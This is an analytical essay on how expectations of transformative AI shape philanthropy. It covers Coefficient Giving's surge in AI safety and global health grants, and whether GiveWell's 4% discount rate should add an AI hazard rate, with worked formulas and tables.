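Berger expected some of his teams to concentrate on existing grantees and others on new groups. If he had to choose, he preferred long-term growth, even though he had just come to expect transformative AI sooner. Suppose a grantmaker has time this year either to renew ten grants of $5 million each or to help start two organisations that would each need $3 million now and $40 million in 2028. Starting the organisations would move $44 million less this year but create room for $80 million in 2028.

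Hiring more grantmakers would ease the problem, and Coefficient Giving planned to add about 70 staff across the organisation in 2026. But it competes for some candidates with AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. In May, its grantmaking staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they routinely hired fewer people than they had planned, and that having one fewer grantmaker would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year.

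### What happened?

Coefficient Giving's AI giving grew faster than planned in 2026. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, about three times the 2025 figure. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Biosecurity giving also grew faster than planned. *Request for proposals biosecurity* had forecast over $100 million for the year, and the team passed $150 million with almost four months to go.

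Much larger grants let a limited number of Coefficient Giving's staff move far more money. Of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that it has made, most came in 2026. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That is more than Coefficient Giving's 2025 total for technical AI safety, which was spread across more than 200 grants.

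It also gave much more to groups it already funded. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, got $36 million in November 2025, and grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, got a $68 million renewal over three years, or about $23 million a year. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years combined.

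Coefficient Giving largely avoided the choice Berger described, at least for its biggest grants, by expanding established groups and funding new ones at the same time. It is trying to find more new groups through *Project Tailwind*, an appeal for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, but staff time is still the main limit on growth.

The 2026 total also overstates how much AI safety groups will spend this year. Coefficient Giving counts what it commits, and grants such as Redwood's and Epoch's cover two or three years. If half of a $1 billion commitment paid for work after 2026, $500 million would be left for this year's research. A smaller total in 2027 wouldn't show that Coefficient Giving had become less worried about AI, because many grantees might already have their money.

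### Belief, budget and process

Shorter timelines can't explain all of this growth, because nearly everything else grew too. AI safety, security and fieldbuilding would get about $630 million of a $2.5 billion budget in 2026 if they had kept their 2024 share of 25%, but they will get over $1 billion. On these rough figures, a little over half of the increase since 2024 comes from a larger total budget and the rest from a larger share.

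Part of the increase in total giving has nothing to do with AI timelines. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and roughly 20%, or over $200 million, in 2025. Good Ventures also wants to give faster. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz are approaching the rate needed to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, a goal they set long before Berger changed his mind about AI. When *Change agents* appeared, they had about $21 billion left, roughly half of it already in their foundation.

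Timelines may also have affected total spending. In March 2025, Berger called it an open question whether Good Ventures should spend much faster because transformative AI seemed closer. He said the answer depended partly on whether his staff could find enough good grants that could use the money quickly. A year later, he described Good Ventures as eager to spend faster.

The change in AI's share also has more than one possible explanation. In the model from the previous section, with η = 1 and equal cost-effectiveness, the share for early-AI bets equals the probability of early arrival. A funder would raise that share from 30% to 46% if its probability rose by the same amount, or if its probability stayed at 30% but its AI safety grants became twice as effective. Coefficient Giving reports both shorter timelines and more productive safety research, so how much its beliefs have changed can't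 be inferred from its budget alone.

Coefficient Giving also has a reason to grow quickly that would apply even if transformative AI were far off. Its staff expect a wave of new donations to AI safety and want organisations to be ready for it, so the head of AI grantmaking argues that money today is worth more than money in two years. This is a good argument for funding groups that can grow, but if the new donations don't arrive, Coefficient Giving may have to keep funding much larger organisations by itself or let them shrink.

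Changes in process have probably done the most to speed up grants. Coefficient Giving simplified approvals for its technical safety proposals in 2025 and extended the effort to its other AI and biosecurity grants in 2026. A typical grant in these areas now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

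A funder with short timelines has good reason to decide faster, because a six-month delay uses up much of the time in which a grant could help. Faster approval would also be useful with long timelines if it didn't lead to many more bad grants. Nobody can judge yet whether it does, because most of Coefficient Giving's largest grants, which it made after shorter investigations than in the past, are less than a year old.

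Global health spending has roughly doubled since 2024, which also suggests that belief in the early arrival of transformative AI hasn't displaced it. Its share of the budget has fallen only because spending on AI safety and biosecurity grew faster. Stanford PACS quotes Tuna as saying that the urgency she feels about global health "hasn't diminished by comparison".

### What outsiders can't see

Coefficient Giving hasn't published an update to its 2018 shares, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining fortune it intends for each worldview. Berger says in his 2026 letter that some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews remain, but he doesn't describe how he and his colleagues make them. A rise in AI spending could mean that long-term causes now have a larger share of the capital, or that they are spending the same share sooner, which would leave less for grantees in 2035.

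The public grants database isn't enough to show how Coefficient Giving's budget changes with its view of AI. The database has generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and in 2025 Berger was considering whether to discontinue it. These other donors often choose a cause before they come to Coefficient Giving. If one of them gives $50 million to reduce lead poisoning, global health's share of the budget goes up even though nobody at Coefficient Giving has changed their mind about AI. Berger has said that the split between causes reflects his leadership team's preferences less than it once did.

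Some money spent on AI safety may also end up in global health. Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity, and it plans to donate any shares it receives in them to a charity that buys malaria nets. It is doing this to keep its AI policy work free of financial interests, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The shares won't produce cash for some time, and nobody knows what they will be worth.

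## Should AI timelines raise the discount rate in GiveWell's models?

Coefficient Giving can respond to shorter AI timelines by moving money between causes. GiveWell is less able to do that because it works only on helping people in poor countries. If it expected transformative AI sooner, it could raise its discount rate, which would lower the estimated value of deworming but barely affect that of programmes that work quickly.

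### What is in the 4%?

In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) settled on a rate of 4% a year, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Yearly rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes | 1.7% | People will probably be richer later, so the same percentage rise in income will matter less to them |
| Temporal uncertainty | 1.4% | Something unforeseen may stop the benefit from arriving |
| Compounding benefits | 0.9% | Better nutrition, lower stress and other gains that the models leave out can build on themselves if they start early |

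GiveWell adds nothing for impatience, whether the donor's or the recipient's.

Transformative AI belongs mostly under temporal uncertainty, which makes up 1.4% of GiveWell's discount rate. GiveWell's examples of this uncertainty are "major changes in economic structure, catastrophe, or political instability", and AI could cause all three. But GiveWell doesn't mention AI there or divide the 1.4% among different kinds of event. The number is a judgement by James Snowden, the researcher who led the work. It excludes the chance that a treated person dies early, which GiveWell accounts for separately in its models.

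If the 1.4% annual allowance in GiveWell's models is the yearly chance that something wipes out the benefit, the total chance is 29% over 24 years and 49% over 48 years. The models would then already assume that a deworming gain has only about an even chance of lasting to its final year.

The other parts of the discount rate are no better supported. The 0.9% was originally 1.9%. Snowden wanted to cut it to zero after long-term evidence on cash transfers showed the gains fading, but his colleague Caitlin McGugan argued that some unmeasured benefits remained. They compromised by roughly halving it. McGugan also thought the overall rate should be 6%, but considered 4% reasonable.

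The 1.7% comes from GiveWell's assumptions that consumption would grow by 3% a year and that η is 1.59. η measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer, much as it measured diminishing returns within a cause in the earlier split-budget model. The value of a 1% rise in consumption is proportional to c^(1−η), where c is the person's current consumption. A year of 3% growth multiplies that value by 1.03^(−0.59), or about 0.983, which is a fall of 1.7%.

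GiveWell was still using a 4% discount rate in mid-2023, and it doesn't appear to have published one that takes AI timelines into account. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how staff asked AI models to find weaknesses in its work on six types of programme. The criticisms staff chose to study further concerned issues like chlorine doses and unreliable syphilis tests, not how transformative AI would affect the programmes' benefits.

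### What have reviewers recommended?

In June and July 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined the discount rate for GiveWell, which paid for the work. In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Kudymowa and Hu recommended raising the rate slightly, to 4.3%, based on the academic literature and conversations with 15 experts and stakeholders. The increase came from a higher growth forecast (3.3% instead of 3%) and a correction to the formula for rising incomes.

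Kudymowa and Hu's review does little to establish whether 1.4% is enough for AI. They kept the figure with low confidence, after spending little time on it, because it fell within the 0.1% to 2.3% range that similar organisations used. Most of those estimates cover only extinction or other catastrophes, while GiveWell's is supposed to include economic upheaval too. Open Philanthropy's global health team, for example, told them that for benefits more than 25 years away it would generally apply a hazard rate of 0.225%, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction. A rate that low hardly changes a calculation about income, and it doesn't account for a future in which everyone survives and becomes rich.

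SoGive, another organisation that analyses charities, did try to account for AI. Kudymowa and Hu report that it considered the risks of nuclear weapons, geopolitical instability, pandemics, AI and other events, and estimated 2.3% in place of GiveWell's 1.4%, though it was very unsure of this figure. After subtracting 0.1 points because the discount rate is itself uncertain, it tentatively suggested an overall rate of 4.8%.

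The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published three evaluations of Kudymowa and Hu's work in January 2026. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) supports the move to 4.3% but finds the numbers behind it enormously uncertain. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) dismisses the choice between 4.0% and 4.3% because the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 percentage points. That seems correct, and the possible adjustments for AI are many times larger.

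In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing GiveWell's 4% discount rate with other rates can mislead, because GiveWell applies it to percentage gains in consumption. A fixed dollar gain loses value faster, since it becomes a smaller percentage of consumption as people get richer. For gains in dollars, GiveWell's assumptions are equivalent to a rate of over 7%. The 3% standard in global health research, or the 5% the Gates Foundation adopted around 2019 for its funding of Gavi, the Global Fund and polio eradication, may therefore be further from GiveWell's rate than it seems.

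### Which programmes does it affect?

The discount rate mainly affects the extra income that children will earn as adults because they were healthier when young, which GiveWell counts for malaria, vitamin A and deworming programmes. It also affects the later benefits of cash transfers. GiveWell didn't apply a discount to deaths prevented in 2020, and by 2023 it was discounting health benefits by only the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty.

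Deworming is the most exposed, because nearly all of its estimated value is later income. If the gain is one unit a year, again starting after eight years and lasting for 40, its present value at a discount rate of r is

(1+r)^−8 × (1−(1+r)^−40)/r

The first part of the formula discounts for the eight-year wait, and the second adds up 40 years of gains, each discounted for its delay after the wait. At 4%, the first part is 0.73 and the second is 19.8 units, so the present value is 14.5 units. Discounting removes almost two thirds of the undiscounted total of 40 units.

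| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Present value | Change from 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | GiveWell's parts without the 1.7% for rising incomes | 21.7 | +50% |
| 4% | GiveWell | 14.5 | None |
| 4.3% | Kudymowa and Hu | 13.5 | −6% |
| 4.8% | SoGive | 12.1 | −16% |
| 5% | One point more than GiveWell | 11.6 | −20% |
| 6% | McGugan | 9.4 | −35% |
| 7% | Three points more than GiveWell | 7.8 | −46% |

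A forum post that urged GiveWell to use shorter AI timelines proposed discount rates of 7% for someone who expects transformative AI around 2040 and 5% for someone who expects it around 2059. It estimated that deworming's cost-effectiveness would fall by 45–46% in the first case and 19% in the second, so the simple formula seems a reasonable substitute for a fuller model.

A 46% fall could easily determine whether a programme gets a grant. A deworming programme that GiveWell rated at 10 times its cash benchmark would drop to about 5.4 times, below the current funding bar of 6 times. A malaria programme would lose much less. If later income made up 30% of its value, a 7% discount rate would reduce the total by about 14%.

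### From a forecast to a hazard rate

To put AI timelines into the model, GiveWell would need to turn a forecast into a yearly probability. The simplest way is to assume that the hazard rate, h, never changes. The chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived after T years is then (1−h)^T. If T is the median forecast, that chance is one half, which gives

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/T)

A median 6 years away, like the Metaculus forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system, gives a hazard rate of 10.9%. A median 10 years away gives 6.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert date of 2050, which is 24 years away, gives 2.8%. (Neither forecast is for transformative AI itself.)

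The full hazard rate h, the annual chance that transformative AI arrives, should be added to the discount rate only if transformative AI would destroy the entire benefit. If it would cancel a share s, the expected loss in the first year is h × s. If the median arrival date is 10 years away and half of the benefit is at stake, that suggests adding about 3.3 percentage points to GiveWell's 4%.

This rule works well when h is small or the benefit comes soon, but it exaggerates the loss over 40 years because AI can cancel the same half of the gain only once. The expected share of the gain left in year t is 1 − s × (1−(1−h)^t), which never falls below one half when s is 0.5. Adding 3.3 points to the discount rate instead keeps shrinking the gain towards zero. The table uses the exact expression and keeps GiveWell's 4% rate for everything else.

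| Median arrival | Hazard rate | Fall in deworming's value if AI cancels all of the gain | If it cancels half | If it cancels a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years away | 10.9% | 88% | 44% | 18% |
| 10 years away | 6.7% | 75% | 38% | 15% |
| 24 years away | 2.8% | 47% | 23% | 9% |

If AI cancels half of the gain, adding h × s to the discount rate lowers the value of deworming by 26% for the 24-year median, close to the exact figure of 23%. For the 6-year median, it lowers the value by 65%, but the exact figure is 44%. Someone with short timelines who used this rule would be much too pessimistic about deworming.

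The table may also count some of the risk twice, because GiveWell's 1.4% could already include AI. If AI would cancel half of the gain and the median is 24 years away, h × s is also 1.4%. GiveWell's current allowance would then cover AI but leave nothing for war, political collapse or any other disaster. With a 6-year median, it would be too small for AI alone. Even if GiveWell replaced the 1.4% with an allowance for AI, deworming's value would fall by 23%.

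Many choices unrelated to AI matter as much as AI timelines do. Dropping the 0.9% for compounding benefits from the discount rate, as Snowden wanted, would raise deworming's value by 23%. That would offset most of the loss from assuming a 24-year median timeline and that AI wipes out half of the gain. So even if GiveWell is wrong about AI timelines, they may not be the weakest part of its rate.

### How much of the gain would AI cancel?

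The answer depends at least as much on s as on when transformative AI arrives, and s is harder to estimate. A worker in rural Kenya might earn $1,000 a year without deworming and $1,130 with it, based on the 13% gain in hourly earnings that Hamory and colleagues found.

If AI kills everyone, s is 100%. Suppose instead that AI makes the world rich and every adult receives $9,000 a year from the proceeds, while the worker's wage stays the same. The extra $130 is then 1.3% of the worker's income. If a given percentage rise in income is equally valuable at any income level, the gain has lost about 89% of its value.

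Now suppose that AI raises all wages tenfold and healthier workers still earn 13% more. GiveWell uses two assumptions that value this gain differently. When it converts income gains into benefits, it treats every doubling of income as equally valuable, which implies an η of 1, so the worker's gain keeps its full value. But GiveWell calculates the discount rate with an η of 1.59, which would reduce the value of the same gain by 74%.

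Kudymowa and Hu criticise this inconsistency for reasons unrelated to AI, though GiveWell knowingly adopted it for convenience. If GiveWell used an η of 1 throughout, the part of its discount rate that accounts for rising incomes would disappear, leaving a rate of 2.3% and raising deworming's value by half. Kudymowa and Hu don't judge which value of η is right. GiveWell would need to choose one before it could estimate how an AI boom would change the value of a deworming grant.

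*Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* argues for a large s because programmes that slowly improve people's economic position look much less attractive if AI goes well and produces extremely fast growth. This is plausible for someone who expects the growth to reach rural Kenya quickly. But poor regions may have to wait for electricity, cheap devices, suitable services or a government willing to share the proceeds.

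A delay like that changes the result a lot. If the median arrival time is 10 years and AI eventually cancels the entire gain, deworming loses 75% of its value when the effect is immediate, but 37% when it takes 15 years to reach the people who were treated. The delay doesn't protect the gain from a catastrophe, so extinction and shared wealth should have separate hazard rates. A funder might reasonably apply the first from the year AI arrives and the second from much later.

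AI could also make some benefits more valuable. The 13% would grow if healthier adults gained more than others from a boom. A child saved from malaria might live much longer if AI improves medicine, although this wouldn't affect the discount rate for income. There is little evidence on how large these effects would be, but they are a reason for GiveWell not to assume that s is close to 100% whenever AI goes well.

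### Are scenarios better than a single rate?

A constant hazard rate also doesn't match the shape of most forecasts. With a 6-year median, it puts a 10.9% chance on arrival in the coming year, more than in any later year, and a 94% chance on arrival within 24 years. Someone whose median is 2032 may think arrival in the next 12 months is very unlikely, but still see a 20% chance that the technology stalls until after 2050. For that person, the constant rate gives too little weight, about 6% instead of 20%, to the scenarios in which deworming has time to produce its benefits.

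A constant hazard rate fits the expert forecasts much better. On the rough combination given earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. A rate of 2.1% a year reproduces both figures and implies a median arrival 32 years away. If AI would cancel half of the gain as soon as it arrived, deworming's value would fall by 19%, about as much as if the discount rate rose from 4% to 5%.

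Uncertainty about the rate itself has the opposite effect. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* argues for using a probability distribution over several rates instead of a single rate, and estimates that this could increase deworming's cost-effectiveness by upwards of 10%, because a low rate adds more value than an equally likely high rate takes away. At 2%, the deworming gain is worth 23.3 units, and at 6% it is worth 9.4. The average, 16.4, is 13% more than the 14.5 units at 4%. Rethink Priorities left the idea out of its review by agreement with GiveWell.

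The same reasoning applies to AI. A funder torn between a 6-year and a 24-year median timeline should calculate deworming's value under each and average the results. If AI would cancel the whole gain, this lowers deworming's value by 67%. Averaging the two hazard rates first lowers it by 76%, which is too much.

GiveWell could go further and replace the constant discount rate with a few scenarios. Suppose it treats a child in 2027 and assigns a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe in 2035, just as the gain from treatment begins. It assigns a 30% chance to an AI boom that reaches the child's region in 2050 and cuts the gain to a quarter from then on, and a 50% chance to nothing unusual happening. The gain is worth nothing in the catastrophe, 67% of its usual value in the boom and 100% in the ordinary future, for an average of 70%. Raising the discount rate to about 5.6% would give the same result.

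But 5.6% would be the wrong rate for other programmes in the same three futures, because no single rate can describe a risk that is small for a few years, large for a decade and then mostly over. A cash transfer whose benefits all arrive by 2035 would lose nothing in any of the futures, but the higher rate would reduce its value by about 6%. A programme that raised incomes only after 2050 would lose 42% of its value, and the higher rate would reduce it by more than that if the gains were far enough away.

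A single rate is easier than scenarios for GiveWell to apply consistently across many programmes, and easier for outsiders to check. The 20%, 30% and 50% are guesses, as is Snowden's 1.4%, but critics can see which future they disagree about when the figures are separate. With the 1.4%, they can only dispute the total. GiveWell could keep 4% for ordinary uncertainty and run a scenario calculation only for programmes that get most of their value from income more than about ten years away. It would first have to take AI out of the 1.4%.

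That would take little extra work, because few of GiveWell's grants depend so heavily on distant income. Its $1.4 million deworming grant in 2025 was about 0.3% of the $418 million it committed that year. GiveWell has told a forum reader that even a 10% discount rate probably wouldn't change its overall choice of top charities, though it would make deworming look worse and could affect some funding gaps more than others. For a malaria programme close to the funding bar, a 10% or 15% cut in the total could still decide whether the grant goes ahead.

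## Does the prospect of transformative AI mean spending global health money faster?

AI timelines can also affect how soon a funder spends its health budget. On 23 July 2026, partly because of AI timelines, Coefficient Giving decided to raise that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The increase nearly doubled the total it had committed to them over the previous decade. Critics such as the forum commenter Dalva wanted the money to go to AI and other causes, though Moskovitz says budgets are rising in every category.

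### Why did Coefficient Giving add $825 million?

The most important reason for spending faster was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the next few years, from Good Ventures and from other donors, many of them newly rich from AI companies. If health charities have $1 billion to spend this year and $3 billion in 2030, the last dollar will do more good this year than in 2030, so spending some of the money earlier saves more lives. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues that donors with money available now, such as Good Ventures, should give first because others can't yet sell their shares.

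In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) imagine ranking every grant they could make over the next 50 years and funding the best ones first until the money runs out. The last grant they can afford sets the funding bar. If they expect to have more money, the bar falls, and some grants they would have rejected this year now pass. Nobody can write such a list, but a rough simulation suggested spending about 8–10% of the remaining assets each year.

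Spending more now should also increase charities' absorptive capacity before the larger sums arrive.

The second reason was the rapid progress of AI. Coefficient Giving thinks that safe transformative AI could reduce the need for health charity by making the world richer, so a fixed health budget should be spent sooner if such AI becomes more likely or is expected earlier. The possibility of an AI catastrophe would be another reason to spend sooner, since any money still unspent when it happened would have helped nobody.

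Berger and Reid, the two people behind the decision, have different AI timelines, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say what they are or whose are shorter. Its announcement of the original $175 million seven months earlier, *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), cited Good Ventures' larger assets and a new comparison of cost-effectiveness, but not AI timelines.

The third reason for the $825 million decision was that Good Ventures wanted to spend sooner. A donor's preference can be a reasonable basis for such a decision because the exact timing often makes little difference to how much good a budget does. In 2020, Coefficient Giving found that a range of spending levels looked nearly equally good, so it followed Tuna and Moskovitz's preference and recommended a round number at the top of the range.

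Coefficient Giving had other reasons to give the extra money to GiveWell. Delegating a large sum to one trusted partner takes little staff time, and GiveWell mostly funds the delivery of health programmes, which is easier to expand than research or advocacy. Berger also sees GiveWell's safer grants as a modest form of worldview diversification. Reid thinks comparing the two organisations' funding bars already accounts for that benefit.

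### What do the funding bars measure?

In 2026, GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, and Coefficient Giving lowered its bar, which is measured in different units, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x.

GiveWell (2026) counts doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day as one unit of value. Its benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar, so one unit costs about $330. A programme has to produce a unit for about $42 to reach 8 times the benchmark, or about $56 to reach 6 times.

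Coefficient Giving measures benefits in units of the value of a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Under its new bar, a health programme can spend up to $100 for each year of healthy life it adds, compared with $50 before. The new bar is roughly the same as the one in 2022 and 2023.

Converting between GiveWell's units and Coefficient Giving's takes judgement. Coefficient Giving gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does. In a 2025 comparison of a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, its estimates of how much good they do were also roughly three times GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving gave both sets of researchers equal weight and decided that 9 times GiveWell's benchmark is about 2,000x.

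On that conversion, GiveWell's new bar is about 1,330x, a third higher than Coefficient Giving's, so moving money from Coefficient Giving's weakest health grants to GiveWell's weakest would do more good. Coefficient Giving says that if GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further, it may raise its own or give GiveWell more money. But its revisions to the conversion had made GiveWell look 44% better. Without them, GiveWell's bar would be about 930x, and there would be no reason to move money to it.

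### A ten-year spending schedule

An example shows how much AI timelines and other donors' money can each change a funder's plans. A hypothetical funder has $10 billion to spend on health over ten years and earns no interest. Returns to each year's spending are logarithmic (η = 1). If nothing else changes from year to year, the funder should spend $1 billion annually, because under any other schedule it could do more good by moving a dollar from a high-spending year to a low-spending one.

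Now suppose there is a 7% chance each year that the need for the money ends, roughly the hazard rate for a median ten years away. A dollar set aside for year t will be useful with probability 0.93^(t−1). The funder should make the expected value of the last dollar equal in every year, so it spends

x_t = $10 billion × 0.93^(t−1) / (1 + 0.93 + … + 0.93^9)

The sum in the denominator is about 7.37. Spending is about $1.36 billion in year one and then falls by 7% a year.

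Now suppose there is no such hazard, but other funders will give $5 billion to the same programmes, spread evenly over years 6 to 10. The programmes will receive $15 billion in total, so an even schedule is $1.5 billion a year. The funder provides all of it for five years, then reduces its spending to $500 million a year when the others start giving.

| Situation | Funder's spending in year 1 | Funder's spending in year 10 | Spent by the end of year 5 |
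|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard, no other funders | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 7% yearly chance that the need ends | $1.36 billion | $0.71 billion | $5.9 billion |
| $5 billion from others in years 6–10 | $1.50 billion | $0.50 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Both | $2.03 billion | $0.06 billion | $8.8 billion |

Other people's money has a larger effect than AI here, as in Coefficient Giving's ranking, but different inputs could reverse the order. The AI hazard raises year-one spending to $1.59 billion if the median arrival date for transformative AI is six years away, but only to $1.13 billion if it is 24 years away. Two decision-makers whose medians differ by 18 years could therefore both want to spend more than $1 billion in year one.

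The result also depends on how fast returns diminish. GiveWell's annual grants are rising from $418 million to about $1 billion while its bar falls by a quarter. If the same opportunities had been available in both years, that would imply an η of about 0.33. At that value, the 7% hazard would raise year-one spending to $2.2 billion, but the effect of other funders' money would still be $1.5 billion. The true η is probably higher, because GiveWell's researchers have found many new opportunities since 2025.

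The 7% is the hardest number to justify because it is the chance that the need ends, which may happen long after transformative AI arrives. If the wealth from AI takes more than ten years to reach rural Congo, the need will last throughout the schedule and the funder should spend evenly. Coefficient Giving's argument is strongest for someone who expects transformative AI to arrive early and its wealth to be shared quickly.

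### Does faster spending help people sooner?

Spending sooner doesn't necessarily help people sooner. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving announced $212 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, partly out of the $1 billion. The bed nets it pays for will reach people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. Nets protect families almost as soon as they arrive, but money spent on schooling might take 15 years to raise anyone's income.

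An online forum post gives an illustrative model of this difference for funders of global health and animal welfare work. The model divides programmes into fast ones, such as pain relief, whose benefits end within a year, and slow ones, such as education, whose benefits build up and gradually fade. The donor's money earns interest, and each year the donor decides how much to spend on each kind. Benefits in later years count only if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

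In the author's example, a fast programme does five times as much good as a slow one in the first year but only a quarter as much over the long run. When the median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2030, the best plan puts more money into fast programmes. The author endorses this conclusion only weakly and warns that the model is sensitive to its inputs.

A rough calculation with the same ratios suggests that fast programmes become the first choice only if the median arrival date for transformative AI is less than about five years away. Suppose a fast programme does 5 units of good at once, while a slow one does 1 unit in its first year and 5% less each year after that, for a total of 20. With the author's 3% discount rate and a constant yearly chance that transformative AI arrives and cancels all later benefits, the slow programme is worth 9.6 units if the median is 24 years away, 7.2 if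 it is ten and 5.6 if it is six. Diminishing returns would still lead a donor with longer timelines to give some money to fast programmes after funding the best slow ones.

The author also assumes a 50% chance that the donor gets a year's warning before AGI and then spends all the remaining money on fast programmes. The possibility of a warning is a reason to keep some money back, but health charities would struggle to use several years' budget in twelve months. A donor who wanted this option would have to pay for staff and supply chains in advance.

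### The case for waiting

Some philanthropists and economists argue that donors should give more slowly. *Patient philanthropy* means investing money now to give away a larger sum later, perhaps after decades. The economist Philip Trammell, who developed the idea, argues that people tend to prefer benefits sooner rather than later, and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who gives everyone's welfare equal weight should therefore be more patient than the recipients would be.

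Waiting to give does more good if the invested money grows faster than the cost of helping someone. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes $4.3 million in 30 years. The donor saves more lives by waiting if saving a life then costs less than 4.3 times what it does today. The cost is likely to rise as poor countries grow richer and deal with the cheapest problems themselves. And a poor family that receives cash today can invest it too, if it would rather have more money later.

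The chance that transformative AI will end the need for the money further weakens the case for waiting. A dollar invested at 5% becomes $1.05 after a year, but with a 7% chance that the need has ended by then, it is worth about 98 cents on average. Waiting then loses money even if costs never rise. If the median arrival date for transformative AI is 24 years away, the dollar is worth $1.02 on average, so waiting could still be better if costs rose by less than 2% a year.

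AI could also make waiting far more profitable. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times. They discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, rather than before AGI arrives. With a tenfold return, a 10% chance that the money would still be needed is enough for waiting to break even.

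This argument for saving is much weaker for global health than for work to influence how AI develops at the crucial moment. AI shares are most likely to rise tenfold in futures where AI makes the world rich, and health charity may matter least in those futures. Other donors also hold AI shares. If every donor's money grows tenfold and η is 1, each dollar does a tenth as much good, which cancels the gain.

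### What if the expected money never comes?

Coefficient Giving admits that the funding it expects may not appear. The amount depends on the value of very volatile assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that supports global health and wellbeing. If each is half of what Coefficient Giving expects, only an eighth of the money will arrive. When Smith asked how large Coefficient Giving might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea what the future would bring".

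The money could also come late. According to Fortune (2026), many newly rich donors will probably use donor-advised funds, which let them claim a tax deduction now and choose charities later. Shares in such a fund have formally been donated, but they don't pay for any bednets until the donor chooses a charity.

Coefficient Giving made a similar forecast in 2021, when it was still Open Philanthropy. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) announced tentative plans to give $500 million a year to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 and 2023. By July 2022 the organisation's available assets had fallen by about 40%, and it cut the 2022 figure to $350 million. In October 2023 it committed $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year.

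GiveWell had relied partly on the larger figure. In 2021 it practised patient philanthropy on a small scale, deciding to hold back about $110 million, a fifth of the money it expected to raise, because it thought it would soon find much better opportunities. But GiveWell says it has been short of funds since 2023, after two years in which money was not its main limit. In 2022 Berger felt some responsibility for GiveWell's funding gap, because he thought news of the planned $500 million had led some donors to hold off.

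In the ten-year example, a funder that spends $1.5 billion a year while it waits for others has $2.5 billion left after year five. If nobody else comes, it must cut its spending to $500 million a year, which does as much harm as losing about 13% of the original $10 billion. If it learns after one year that nobody else is coming, it can spend about $940 million in each of the other nine, and the harm is equivalent to losing about 1%. A one-off surge is therefore much less risky than a five-year plan, and Coefficient Giving says it will correct course as it learns more.

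Coefficient Giving also thinks the future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero. This uncertainty justifies less acceleration than the average forecast alone would, because when returns diminish, a shortfall does more harm than an equally large windfall does good. Suppose other funders are equally likely to give $10 billion or nothing in years 6 to 10, and the funder finds out which only at the end of year five. The average is still $5 billion, but the best plan is to spend about $1.22 billion a year until then, rather than the $1.5 billion that would be best if the $5 billion were certain.

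The two main reasons for spending faster could also both fail if AI progress stalls. The new donors may then have far less to give, because much of their expected money depends on AI companies' success, while poor countries will still need health charity for decades. A funder that had planned for both the hazard and the other donors would have spent $8.8 billion of its $10 billion by year five, leaving about $230 million a year. Coefficient Giving's choice looks best if AI progress continues and worst if it stops, so its surge in health spending is partly a bet on early AI.

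### Can GiveWell use the money well?

GiveWell has grown faster in 2026 than it or Coefficient Giving expected. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving thought operational limits would probably stop GiveWell from spending all of its $175 million in 2026. In March, GiveWell planned to grant at least $500 million that year. By July it had already committed over $400 million, and in November GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) forecast more than $1 billion.

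More staff account for much of the growth. GiveWell reports that its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. It directed $397 million in 2024 (GiveWell 2025), or roughly $10 million for each of the original 38 researchers. If it directed $1 billion in 2026, that would be about $13 million for each of the 79.

GiveWell is also looking for larger grants. Its *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, including $64 million of GiveWell's own money. In a year when GiveWell's grants add up to $1 billion, this one would be more than a quarter of the total. The money will buy 92 million nets, half of which GiveWell thinks nobody would otherwise have distributed. GiveWell estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each, and says it investigated this grant more rigorously than most.

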